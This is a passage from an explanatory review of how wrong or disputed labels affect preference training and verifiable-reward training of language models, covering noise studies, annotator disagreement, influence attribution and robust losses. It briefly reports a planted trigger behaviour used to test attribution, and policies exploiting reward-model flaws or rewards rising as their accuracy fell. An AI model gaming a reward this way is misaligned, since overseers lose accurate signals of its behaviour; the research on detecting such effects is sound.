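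The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models write two responses each to a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on these pairs. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The researchers used a reward model to choose between two refusals, but choosing at random gave similar results, so for most pairs it hardly mattered which response was labelled better. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the most distinct responses prevented the drop in refusals.

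As with one-example training in RLVR, a change in behaviour after training on one pair is therefore no proof that the label was wrong.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Surprising labels carry so much weight that a few of them can change which language model ranks first. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a single score for each language model, then ranks the models by score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence with a first-order approximation, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes swapped the top two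 models.

In both of those votes, one of the two leading models lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The formula gives such upsets a weight near 1, votes between two equal models a weight of a half, and expected wins over weak models almost no weight. Huang and colleagues showed the two votes to GPT-5.1, which rated both as different from what a typical user would prefer. The votes may not have been mistakes, though, since the visitors may have liked the weaker model's answer.

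Flipping these votes would have had only slightly more effect than removing them. Removing a surprising vote with a weight of 0.953 changes the total pull by 0.953, while flipping it changes the pull by 1, because the weights of the two possible labels add up to 1.

The result doesn't carry over to training a language model. The researchers searched for the worst case, and they found that a ranking is more fragile when the scores are close. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. The outcome was also a comparison between two numbers, which a tiny change in either number can reverse. A policy's behaviour has similar thresholds, for example when it is almost equally likely to refuse a request or to comply, but no one has shown that two preference pairs in a large dataset can move a policy across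 one.

### Raising the noise rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, were the first to systematically measure how flipped preference pairs affect DPO training of language models. They collected published estimates of how often human and AI preference labels disagree with a more trusted judge, and most were between 20 and 40 per cent. They then treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped some of them, and trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarise posts or answer as an assistant. They measured how often the trained model's responses beat the untrained model's.

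Raising the noise rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30 per cent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 per cent. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45 per cent noise. At 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

The fitted margin behaves in nearly the opposite way, since $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ falls steeply at first and slowly later. The two differ probably because a win rate depends mainly on whether the policy moves in the right direction, and less on the size of the margin. At low noise rates, there are too few wrong labels to reverse that direction. Close to 50 per cent, the correct labels have such a small majority that chance can reverse it for many kinds of response.

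Gao and colleagues compared random flips with flips concentrated on pairs of similar quality and found no significant difference at the same noise rate. Based on the weights, random flips should do more damage, because they also reverse clear-cut pairs. Perhaps the responses, all from one small model, rarely differed enough in quality for the weights to vary much. A stronger KL penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

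The newest figures come from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes over 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three random seeds, and compared it with a model trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50 per cent against that model means the flips made no difference.

| Labels flipped at random | Win rate against training on the original labels |
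|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

The losses again grow with the noise. They look larger than in the 2024 study partly because the opponent is a well-trained model rather than an untrained one.

The original labels also contained errors. Two robust versions of the DPO loss, designed to discount suspect labels, beat ordinary DPO by a few points even when Luo and colleagues hadn't flipped any labels. If a fifth of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30 per cent at random would bring the total to 38 per cent, close to where Gao and colleagues saw performance fall fastest.

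*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested flipped preference labels, where the probability of a flip depends on the pair. As the share of flipped labels rose, DPO and a related method, SimPO, lost performance faster than the robust versions.

In the run with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 1,985 flips lowered the win rate by 4.1 points. That is an average of 0.002 points per flip, or about a twenty-fifth of one of the 2,000 test prompts. The win rate varied by about one point between seeds, so the effect of a single flip is too small to detect this way. As with wrong reference answers in RLVR, an average also doesn't show how the model now answers the flipped prompt or closely related ones.

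### When annotators disagree

All these experiments need a true preference to flip. A proof can settle whether the reference answer to a maths problem is right, but the best available evidence for which of two letters of condolence is better is people's preferences, which differ.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all chose a tie or a slight preference. By this measure, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

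The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why the annotators disagreed. A disagreement could have several causes. More than 75 per cent involved causes such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. In one case, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Factual errors and broken output contributed to only 14 per cent of the cases in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Even these aren't all careless labels, since two annotators can notice the same error and differ about how much it matters.

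Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. If four annotators split three to one and all four labels are used in training, the formula for $\varepsilon$ implies that the margin settles at $\log 3$, or about 1.1, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the first response. A majority vote removes the opposing label, so the margin can keep growing.

In practice, keeping all the labels wasn't enough. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on all the labels, and both kinds were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when the annotators agreed, and still 0.66 when most of them had called the pair a tie. A reward model has to predict from the text alone which pairs people will disagree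 about, and these models did so poorly. A policy trained against them would learn to produce the majority's choice on disputed pairs as confidently as it learns to avoid plain mistakes.

#### SEAL and the indistinguishable pairs

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared the human labels on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness with the scores of an open reward model trained on that dataset. The reward model scored the rejected response higher on 26 per cent of the pairs. This included 8 per cent that an earlier version, not trained on the dataset, had ranked as the humans did. So training on a label doesn't guarantee that the model's ranking will match it, because the other pairs can outweigh it.

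The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response as helpful or not and harmless or not, and derived a preference from the marks. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked as the humans did. On the pairs where both versions contradicted the label, it agreed with the human only 34 per cent of the time. (These rates must leave out ties, which were too common for an agreement rate of 86 per cent otherwise.)

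When two separately trained models both disagree with the annotator, the label may well be wrong, but the models may also share a preference that the annotator didn't have. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and AI judges match human ratings less well when people disagree or the responses are of similar quality, which makes models less reliable for checking the pairs that most need checking.

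GPT-4 Turbo's marks showed no difference between the two responses in 73 per cent of the dataset's pairs. The reward model's scores for the two were often nearly equal, and Revel and colleagues often couldn't tell the responses apart in the pairs they read themselves. Light rewording also changed some of the reward model's preferences. After another model rewrote the style of a random 1 per cent of the pairs, the reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74 to 71 per cent, even though the researchers kept only texts whose marks for helpfulness and harmlessness hadn't changed.

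They conclude that such ambiguous entries explain part of the 26 per cent. When two responses are too close to call, the margin is near zero and either label has a weight of about a half. A "wrong" label on such a pair affects training no more strongly than a right one, and the distinction between them may be meaningless. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the similarity between the responses can do more harm than which one is labelled as preferred.

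### Error, ambiguity and values

Even when a true margin exists, one label that contradicts it doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. Luo and colleagues consider a judge who knows the true margin $d$ and must decide from a single annotation whether the label was reversed. If reversed and faithful labels are equally common, the judge will be wrong at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of the time, which is 4.7 per cent at a margin of 3 and 27 per cent at a margin of 1. Reversed labels are usually rarer than faithful ones, so a contrary label is even less likely to be a reversal. If one label in ten is reversed, a contrary label has a 69 per cent chance of being a reversal at a margin of 3, but only a 23 per cent chance at a margin of 1.

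Some minority labels are plain errors, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or misses an arithmetic mistake. Treating these labels as noise is right in principle, but the majority may be wrong instead. If three annotators like the layout of an answer and the fourth checks the sums and finds them wrong, a majority vote discards the only correct label. Majority voting works when annotators make mistakes independently, but fails when they are misled by the same feature of an answer.

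Ambiguous pairs differ from mislabelled ones because no fact makes either label wrong. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it agrees to pretend and shows a command prompt. A split vote is the correct measurement for a pair like this, and deleting the minority label turns a near tie into a clear preference that no group of people has. Marking the pair as a tie, or leaving it out, would be more accurate.

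An annotator may also have no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions they have no view on, and may answer differently a few months later. They distinguish these non-attitudes from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and artefacts of the questionnaire. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, using constructed preferences with caution, and improving the questionnaire when it produces artefacts.

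Labels that don't reflect an annotator's opinion are noise by any definition, but they occur in the majority as well as the minority, so a developer who removes only the dissenting labels keeps the noise in the majority. These labels also cause systematic error instead of simply cancelling out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, although the filter may also have removed some people whose views really were different.

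When annotators disagree because their values differ, the minority label is accurate. For example, one MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response says that there are none, and the other lists some. Annotators who disagree about this may each answer consistently and for good reasons. Treating the minority's labels as noise records a preference that those annotators don't have. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) objects to discarding such disagreement as annotation error, because doing so erases the variety of values that the data should capture. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent particular social groups, and argues that the method of combining labels determines which interpretations the model is exposed to.

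A developer who accepts this still has to decide what the model should say about the pet. A single policy has to give some answer, and any answer will disappoint one of the groups. The developer must choose whose preferences should count, or whether the model should set out both views, and can't make that choice from a noise rate.

We can't tell from the labels alone whether annotators were careless or sincerely disagreed. If 30 per cent of the labels go against the majority, the fitted margin is 0.85 in either case. Asking the same people again, with the question reworded and the responses in reverse order, would expose many of the careless answers. It would not expose an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind", because that person's answers would be consistent.

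## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Checking a random sample of labels is a good way to estimate a noise rate but a poor way to find one particular wrong label. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 random labels and finds no errors. If 3 per cent of the dataset's labels were wrong, the chance of this result would be just under 5 per cent, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. The reviewer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the noise rate is below about 3 per cent. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, that still allows about 300 wrong ones. To lower that limit to ten, the reviewer would need to check about 2,600 labels and find no errors.

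If only one of the 10,000 labels is wrong, checking 500 of them gives a 5% chance of finding it, and a 50% chance requires checking 5,000. If 100 labels are wrong, checking 500 will find five of them on average.

Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1 per cent of correct labels would raise about 100 false alarms while checking all 10,000 for the one real error. Zhu and Kang guarded against this by revising each correction to their database queries until a second person approved it. A third person settled the only two disagreements. When they audited the AI judge that screened their maths labels, they drew a new sample after each change to its instructions, because a judge will naturally do well on the examples that prompted the change.

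### Where to look first

A targeted search begins with labels that conflict with other evidence. The easiest evidence to obtain is the policy's own majority answer, the most common final answer among several rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26 per cent of MATH-500 problems and 73 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. If 100 of 10,000 labels were wrong and the problems were like those in MATH-500, the majority answer would contradict about 2,560 correct labels. At best, one flagged label in 27 would be wrong, nearly four times the rate in a random check. On problems as hard as AIME's, the figure would be one in 74.

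This search misses some of the most harmful labels. If a reference answer repeats the mistake the policy usually makes, the majority answer matches the label and the search doesn't flag it. A different model may make different mistakes, but adding more models helps less than their number suggests. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

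Rewards recorded during training can also help identify wrong labels. If no rollout ever matches a label, the label may be wrong or the problem may be too hard. A more useful sign of a wrong label is that an answer it penalises keeps becoming more common, because training on correct labels for other prompts may be making that answer more likely through the shared weights. Yang and colleagues saw this in a run where half the labels were wrong. Early in training, the majority answer became correct on a growing share of mislabelled prompts, and this share grew about as fast as it did for correctly labelled prompts. The two groups diverged later.

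A popular rule from image classification treats examples with a small training loss as clean. It fails badly here because a small loss in GRPO often means that every rollout got the same reward. When Yang and colleagues applied the rule to a dataset with 50 per cent active noise (wrong labels that the policy can match), average maths accuracy fell from 35.5 to 18.1 per cent, below the untrained model's 24.8 per cent.

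For coding tasks, developers can look for weak tests before training starts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 sampled programs per task to predict which test sets would reward faulty code. Repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the false positives.

### Influence estimates

Influence methods start from a model's behaviour and estimate which training examples made it more likely. The standard formula, which Koh and Liang published in 2017, is

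$$I(z, z') = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test example and $L$ is the loss. $I$ is the rate at which the loss on $z'$ changes as $z$ gets more weight in training, so a negative value means that $z$ makes the answer in $z'$ more likely. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be the inner product of two gradients, like the earlier one for a single training step. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of the training loss's second derivatives, which measure how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights quickly raises the loss on the other examples, so a single example has less effect.

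Take a model with two weights and loss gradients of (3, 1) for the training example and (2, 1) for the test example. The plain inner product is 7, of which the first weight contributes 6. If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second,

$$I = -\left(\frac{2 \times 3}{10} + \frac{1 \times 1}{0.5}\right) = -2.6$$

and the second weight now contributes most of the influence.

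The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss. It also requires inverting a table with one row and one column per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that table has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, adapted the method to preference training. They fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on a popular Anthropic dataset. Afterwards, the models agreed with more than 80 per cent of a set of stereotyped statements, up from under 40 per cent. To look for the examples responsible, the researchers applied the formula to the next-token loss for supervised fine-tuning, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model and the DPO loss for DPO.

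A policy trained with PPO learns from its own responses and isn't trained on the preference pairs, so each pair's influence on the policy couldn't be scored directly. Its influence on the reward model was scored instead. Those scores don't show which responses the policy generated during training or which flaws in the reward model it exploited.

Li and colleagues support their method with two findings: the scores broadly tracked the changes in behaviour, and pairs they had picked out as harmful mostly scored as expected. Retraining without those pairs would provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues also justify their approximation by calling the losses convex, but the preference losses are convex as functions of the margin between two responses, not as functions of a neural network's weights.

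### When later data depend on earlier updates

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data. Removing a label changes one update, so the policy generates slightly different rollouts for the next batch, which change later updates. Standard influence methods assume a fixed dataset, so they don't account for these later changes.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied one round of PPO at a time because the data stay fixed within a round. They scored each recorded action by how well its gradient matched the direction that would improve the policy's expected return. In a simple grid game, many of the most harmful records had advantages with the wrong sign. Wrong labels also produce such advantages, so the method might help find them.

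Hu and colleagues estimated the direction of improvement from the same batch of records, so if an answer key is wrong, a target built from its rewards will make the wrong label look helpful. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) selects prompts for RLVR by their estimated influence. It sets aside part of the training data as the target, and that part would contain the same kinds of error. A search for wrong labels needs a target whose answers someone has checked separately.

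An estimate of a record's effect based on one round can also have the wrong sign. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found records in a moon-landing game that seemed harmful at first but helped over several rounds. The paper's method tracks how a record affects later rounds, including the data the policy collects. The paper compared the method's predictions with the results of removing groups of records and retraining. On two simulated robots, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler gradient method.

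Those correlations are low, but the scores were still useful for filtering. When Liu and colleagues used them to discard records while training a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, toxicity fell more than three times as fast as with ordinary training. Discarding many records can work even when many individual scores are wrong, but tracing a behaviour to one label requires that label's score to be right.

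Replaying the recorded data without an example's update can give an effect with the opposite sign from letting the changed model collect new data (Rege, 2026, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*). For example, a wrong label might make a slip more common, and correct labels on later prompts might then penalise the slip so often that it ends up rarer than before. A replay would miss those extra penalties. Rege proves that, in general, no amount of replaying can recover the effect of collecting new data.

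The proof has an exception for cases where the model affects future data only through its choice of actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. RLVR comes close, since the prompts are fixed and developers can calculate the probability of every rollout. But the estimate would require reweighting thousands of long rollouts, which would probably make it too noisy to use.

#### A test with a known cause

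Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether an attribution method could find the GRPO rollouts that had received a bonus reward for a planted behaviour. The behaviour was answering one nonsense word with another. After a short round of supervised training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model received the bonus for a random half of such answers, and only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps.

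| Result | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts that triggered the behaviour after training | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Correct picks, best gradient method | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Correct picks, ranking by gradient size alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Correct picks expected by chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The gradient methods did over four times better than chance, but so did ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the behaviour. In GRPO, a group contributes nothing to the gradient unless its rewards differ. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. Among the early steps, where the bonus applied, no method did noticeably better than chance.

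Nautiyal then compared individual rollouts within a group. The results varied between seeds, and one seed's result reversed with a fresh set of rollouts from the same model. But the gradient of the planted word alone matched the behaviour on all three seeds. Attribution might therefore work better for particular words than for whole rollouts, at least when the behaviour consists of a single word.

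#### Retraining without the example

The direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and train again. Nautiyal did this with three seeds in an earlier version of the experiment. Removing the rollouts with a bonus lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen rollouts changed nothing.

Comparing one run with an example to one run without it would not be enough to measure the example's effect. The three runs in the table had identical settings apart from the seed, yet the behaviour appeared on anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the test prompts. A single comparison could therefore show a 60-point difference due entirely to chance.

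Given the earlier standard deviation of 1.3 points between seeds, researchers would need about 27 runs with the example and 27 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point effect on a benchmark score at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect an effect of a thousandth of a point, the earlier estimate for a single wrong label, they would need more than 26 million of each. Retraining is a realistic test only if researchers measure something the label affects strongly, such as the policy's answer to the mislabelled prompt.

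### Correcting the rewards

If nobody can find the wrong labels, training might still compensate for them on average. Suppose a verifier makes random errors, with a false-positive rate of $\rho_+$ and a false-negative rate of $\rho_-$, so that $J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$. The backward correction replaces each observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho_+}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 10 per cent and a false-negative rate of 20 per cent, $J$ is 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct response then gets $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one gets $0.1 \times 1.29 - 0.9 \times 0.14 = 0$. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give. But individual rewards are still wrong, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies them, which makes the updates noisier.

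The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. One version gives accepted responses a weight of $\rho_-$ and rejected ones a weight of $-(1-\rho_-)$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the same example. Correct responses average $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$, and wrong ones average $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$. Training therefore pushes down wrong responses and, on average, leaves correct ones alone. The false-positive rate affects only the strength of that push.

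According to Gupta and Joshi, developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected responses to a small verifier model. They say both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. In a test where the verifier wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* similarly estimates how often rewards flip and corrects for it, and also assumes that the flips are random.

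A wrong reference answer breaks that assumption, because its errors all fall on one prompt. In the earlier example of one flipped label among 10,000 two-answer questions, the average $J$ was 0.9998. The backward correction would change the rewards by about 0.02 per cent and leave the update for the flipped prompt pointing the wrong way. Neither correction has been tested against errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

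#### Five algorithms at 50 per cent noise

Zhu and Kang tested whether modified algorithms could make up for wrong reference answers. They mislabelled half of their maths problems with the model's own mistakes and compared plain GRPO with five alternatives:

- Dr. GRPO, which drops two of GRPO's normalisations
- TIS, which corrects for small differences between the software that writes the rollouts and the software that trains the policy
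- DAPO, which discards groups with identical rewards and clips increases less tightly than decreases
- SAPO, which adapts the clipping to each group's advantages
- PGFC, the forward correction, which they supplied with the true noise rates

None of the methods beat plain GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. They also showed no benefit when the models had several attempts at each problem. On the database queries, which contained real human errors, PGFC again brought no consistent improvement and made one 120-billion-parameter model significantly worse.

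PGFC is the only one of the five methods designed for wrong rewards, so the other four results are less surprising than they may sound. The PGFC test shows that knowing the overall noise rate helps little when errors are fixed to particular prompts, as wrong reference answers always are. It doesn't show that the correction fails on random errors, because the errors in the test violated PGFC's main assumption.

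### Replacing labels during training

Yang and colleagues propose a correction designed for wrong reference answers, called Online Label Refinement. For the first few passes through the data, training uses the original labels and records the majority answer to each prompt. After that, the method replaces a prompt's label with the current majority answer if two conditions hold:

1. The share of rollouts that give the majority answer has been rising, with a fitted slope above a set threshold (0.05 worked best).
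2. The current majority answer is also the most frequent one over all passes so far.

The method relies on correct labels for other prompts to improve the policy's answers to the mislabelled ones. The researchers prove that this happens under certain conditions, including that the policy initially prefers the correct answer to the wrong label and that correct answers to different prompts tend to have similar gradients.

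The next table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in per cent, after training on 800 problems. The untrained model scored 24.8.

| Wrong labels | Inactive noise, plain GRPO | Inactive noise, with refinement | Active noise, plain GRPO | Active noise, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
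| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Refinement helped in every row, though the gains varied erratically. At 90 per cent active noise, it only returned the model to about its starting performance. With 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, refinement added 3.6 points under active noise and 5.6 under inactive.

Refinement fails when the policy grows steadily more confident in a wrong answer, because refinement then overwrites a correct label. The same problem can occur when a model trains only on majority answers, without reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps while the rewards kept rising.

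The method could also do more harm than good in a nearly clean dataset. In the run with 50 per cent active noise, it selected more than 40 per cent of the prompts, and the accuracy of the majority answers on these was above 90 per cent and approached 100. If it selected 4,000 prompts from a dataset of 10,000 with one wrong label, and 99 per cent of their majority answers were correct, it would introduce about 40 wrong labels and have, at best, a fair chance of fixing the original one. With the best setting, the method also waited five passes before replacing any labels, and many training runs end before that.

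### Robust preference losses

DPO gives a flipped preference pair a large weight once the model has learned to prefer the response labelled as worse. Several modified losses are designed to limit the damage. The oldest is label smoothing. The developer chooses a suspected flip rate $c$, and the loss treats each label as correct with probability $1-c$, which subtracts $c$ from every pair's weight. A later loss, rDPO, rescales the weights so that the effects of random flips at rate $c$ cancel out on average.

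Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that neither loss reduces the influence of an extreme flip to zero. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's usual weight by the probability the model gives to its label, raised to a power $\gamma$:

$$w(m) = \left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}\right)^{\gamma} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

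The first factor shrinks towards zero as the label becomes less probable. The table compares the weights when $c$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 2. The figures for Hölder-DPO leave out a constant factor, so only the ratios within its row are meaningful.

| Loss | Flipped pair, margin −3 | Any pair at the start, margin 0 | Correct pair, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 |
| Label smoothing | 0.853 | 0.400 | −0.053 |
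| rDPO | 1.078 | 0.625 | 0.172 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.002 | 0.125 | 0.043 |

Under DPO, the flipped pair has 20 times the weight of the correct pair. Under Hölder-DPO, it has one twentieth of the correct pair's weight. Label smoothing barely reduces the flipped pair's weight. It also gives the correct pair a negative weight, which stops the model from becoming too confident.

rDPO gives the flipped pair even more weight than DPO does. This works out over many similar pairs. If 10 per cent of them are flipped, the average pull is $0.9 \times 0.172 - 0.1 \times 1.078 \approx 0.047$, exactly what DPO would give with clean labels. But a single flipped pair with no correct counterparts pulls harder under rDPO than under plain DPO, so a loss that is provably robust to a noise rate can be worse for one wrong label.

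Hölder-DPO gives flipped and correct pairs the same weight at the start of training, because every margin is zero until the model has learned from other pairs which labels are improbable. It also assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is false for close calls, where either label has a probability of about a half. Correct labels to which the model gives a low probability, such as one from the only annotator who checked the sums, lose their influence too.

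In experiments with deliberately flipped labels, Hölder-DPO did better than the other losses. With 40 per cent of labels flipped in a multilingual dataset, a 12-billion-parameter model achieved a win rate of 64.7 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for DPO and 59.9 per cent for rDPO. The method can also estimate the noise rate and list the suspect pairs without any clean data. On film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped, 93 per cent of the pairs it listed were flipped, but it estimated the noise rate at only 24 per cent. Changing $\gamma$ from 2 to 8 raised that estimate to 44 per cent and lowered the precision to 79 per cent.

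Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the Anthropic dataset without adding any flips, and it estimated a noise rate of about 25 per cent. This figure is rough because the estimate depends heavily on $\gamma$. When they read the listed pairs, they often found that both responses complied with a harmful request, so neither was a good one to prefer. Removing the listed pairs improved results with every loss they tried, and plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. A developer who can train twice may therefore get better results by using a robust loss to find suspect pairs and then training on the rest with an ordinary loss.

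### Measures for collecting and using labels

A second label is most valuable for examples where a wrong label would affect training most. In preference data, those are the pairs whose labels get the lowest probability from a trained reward model. In RLVR, prompts on which only one or two rollouts match the reference answer are good candidates, since GRPO gives a lone match a large advantage. Some newer algorithms give it even more weight. Budianu and Bejar's *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* points out that the method it studies weights a success by $(N-K)/K$, where $K$ of $N$ rollouts succeed. One success in eight gets a weight of 7, compared with 2.65 in GRPO.

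This exact way of choosing labels to recheck seems to be untested, but related methods have worked. One is the filtering with Hölder-DPO. Another comes from a study, cited by Gupta and Joshi, of training on majority answers. Obtaining correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. Developers should also recheck some labels at random. If they recheck only labels that conflict with the model's predictions, every correction will move the data towards those predictions.

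Capping how often a problem is repeated in training limits how many rollouts are graded against a wrong label. The cap needs to count near-duplicates as repeats, because a problem that appears 20 times in slightly different wording has 20 times as many rollouts graded against its answer. Nobody seems to have tested a cap as a defence against wrong labels. It would also limit the repetition that helps the policy learn from correct labels and gives Online Label Refinement the history it needs.

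Two people should check every label in a very small dataset, because each label has more influence there and there are few enough to check them all. A dataset with only one prompt should always be checked. Of the measures for correcting labels, a complete check by two people has the best direct evidence. Zhu and Kang checked all 600 of their database queries this way, and every model did better when trained on the corrected set.

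Developers should also keep the full text of rollouts, along with their rewards, so that they can check what a suspect label rewarded. Nautiyal's training logs stored only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so the comparison of individual rollouts had to use newly written ones.

Behavioural tests outside the trained task can catch changes that the training reward doesn't measure. OpenAI used 44 unrelated questions to identify models that had learned from bad advice, and Li and colleagues found that models increasingly agreed with stereotypes after training on general preference data. Such results can be hard to interpret, because most of the change that Li and colleagues found came from supervised training on the preferred responses, before preference labels were used to compare answers. To show that a particular label caused a change, developers would still have to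 correct it and train again with several seeds.
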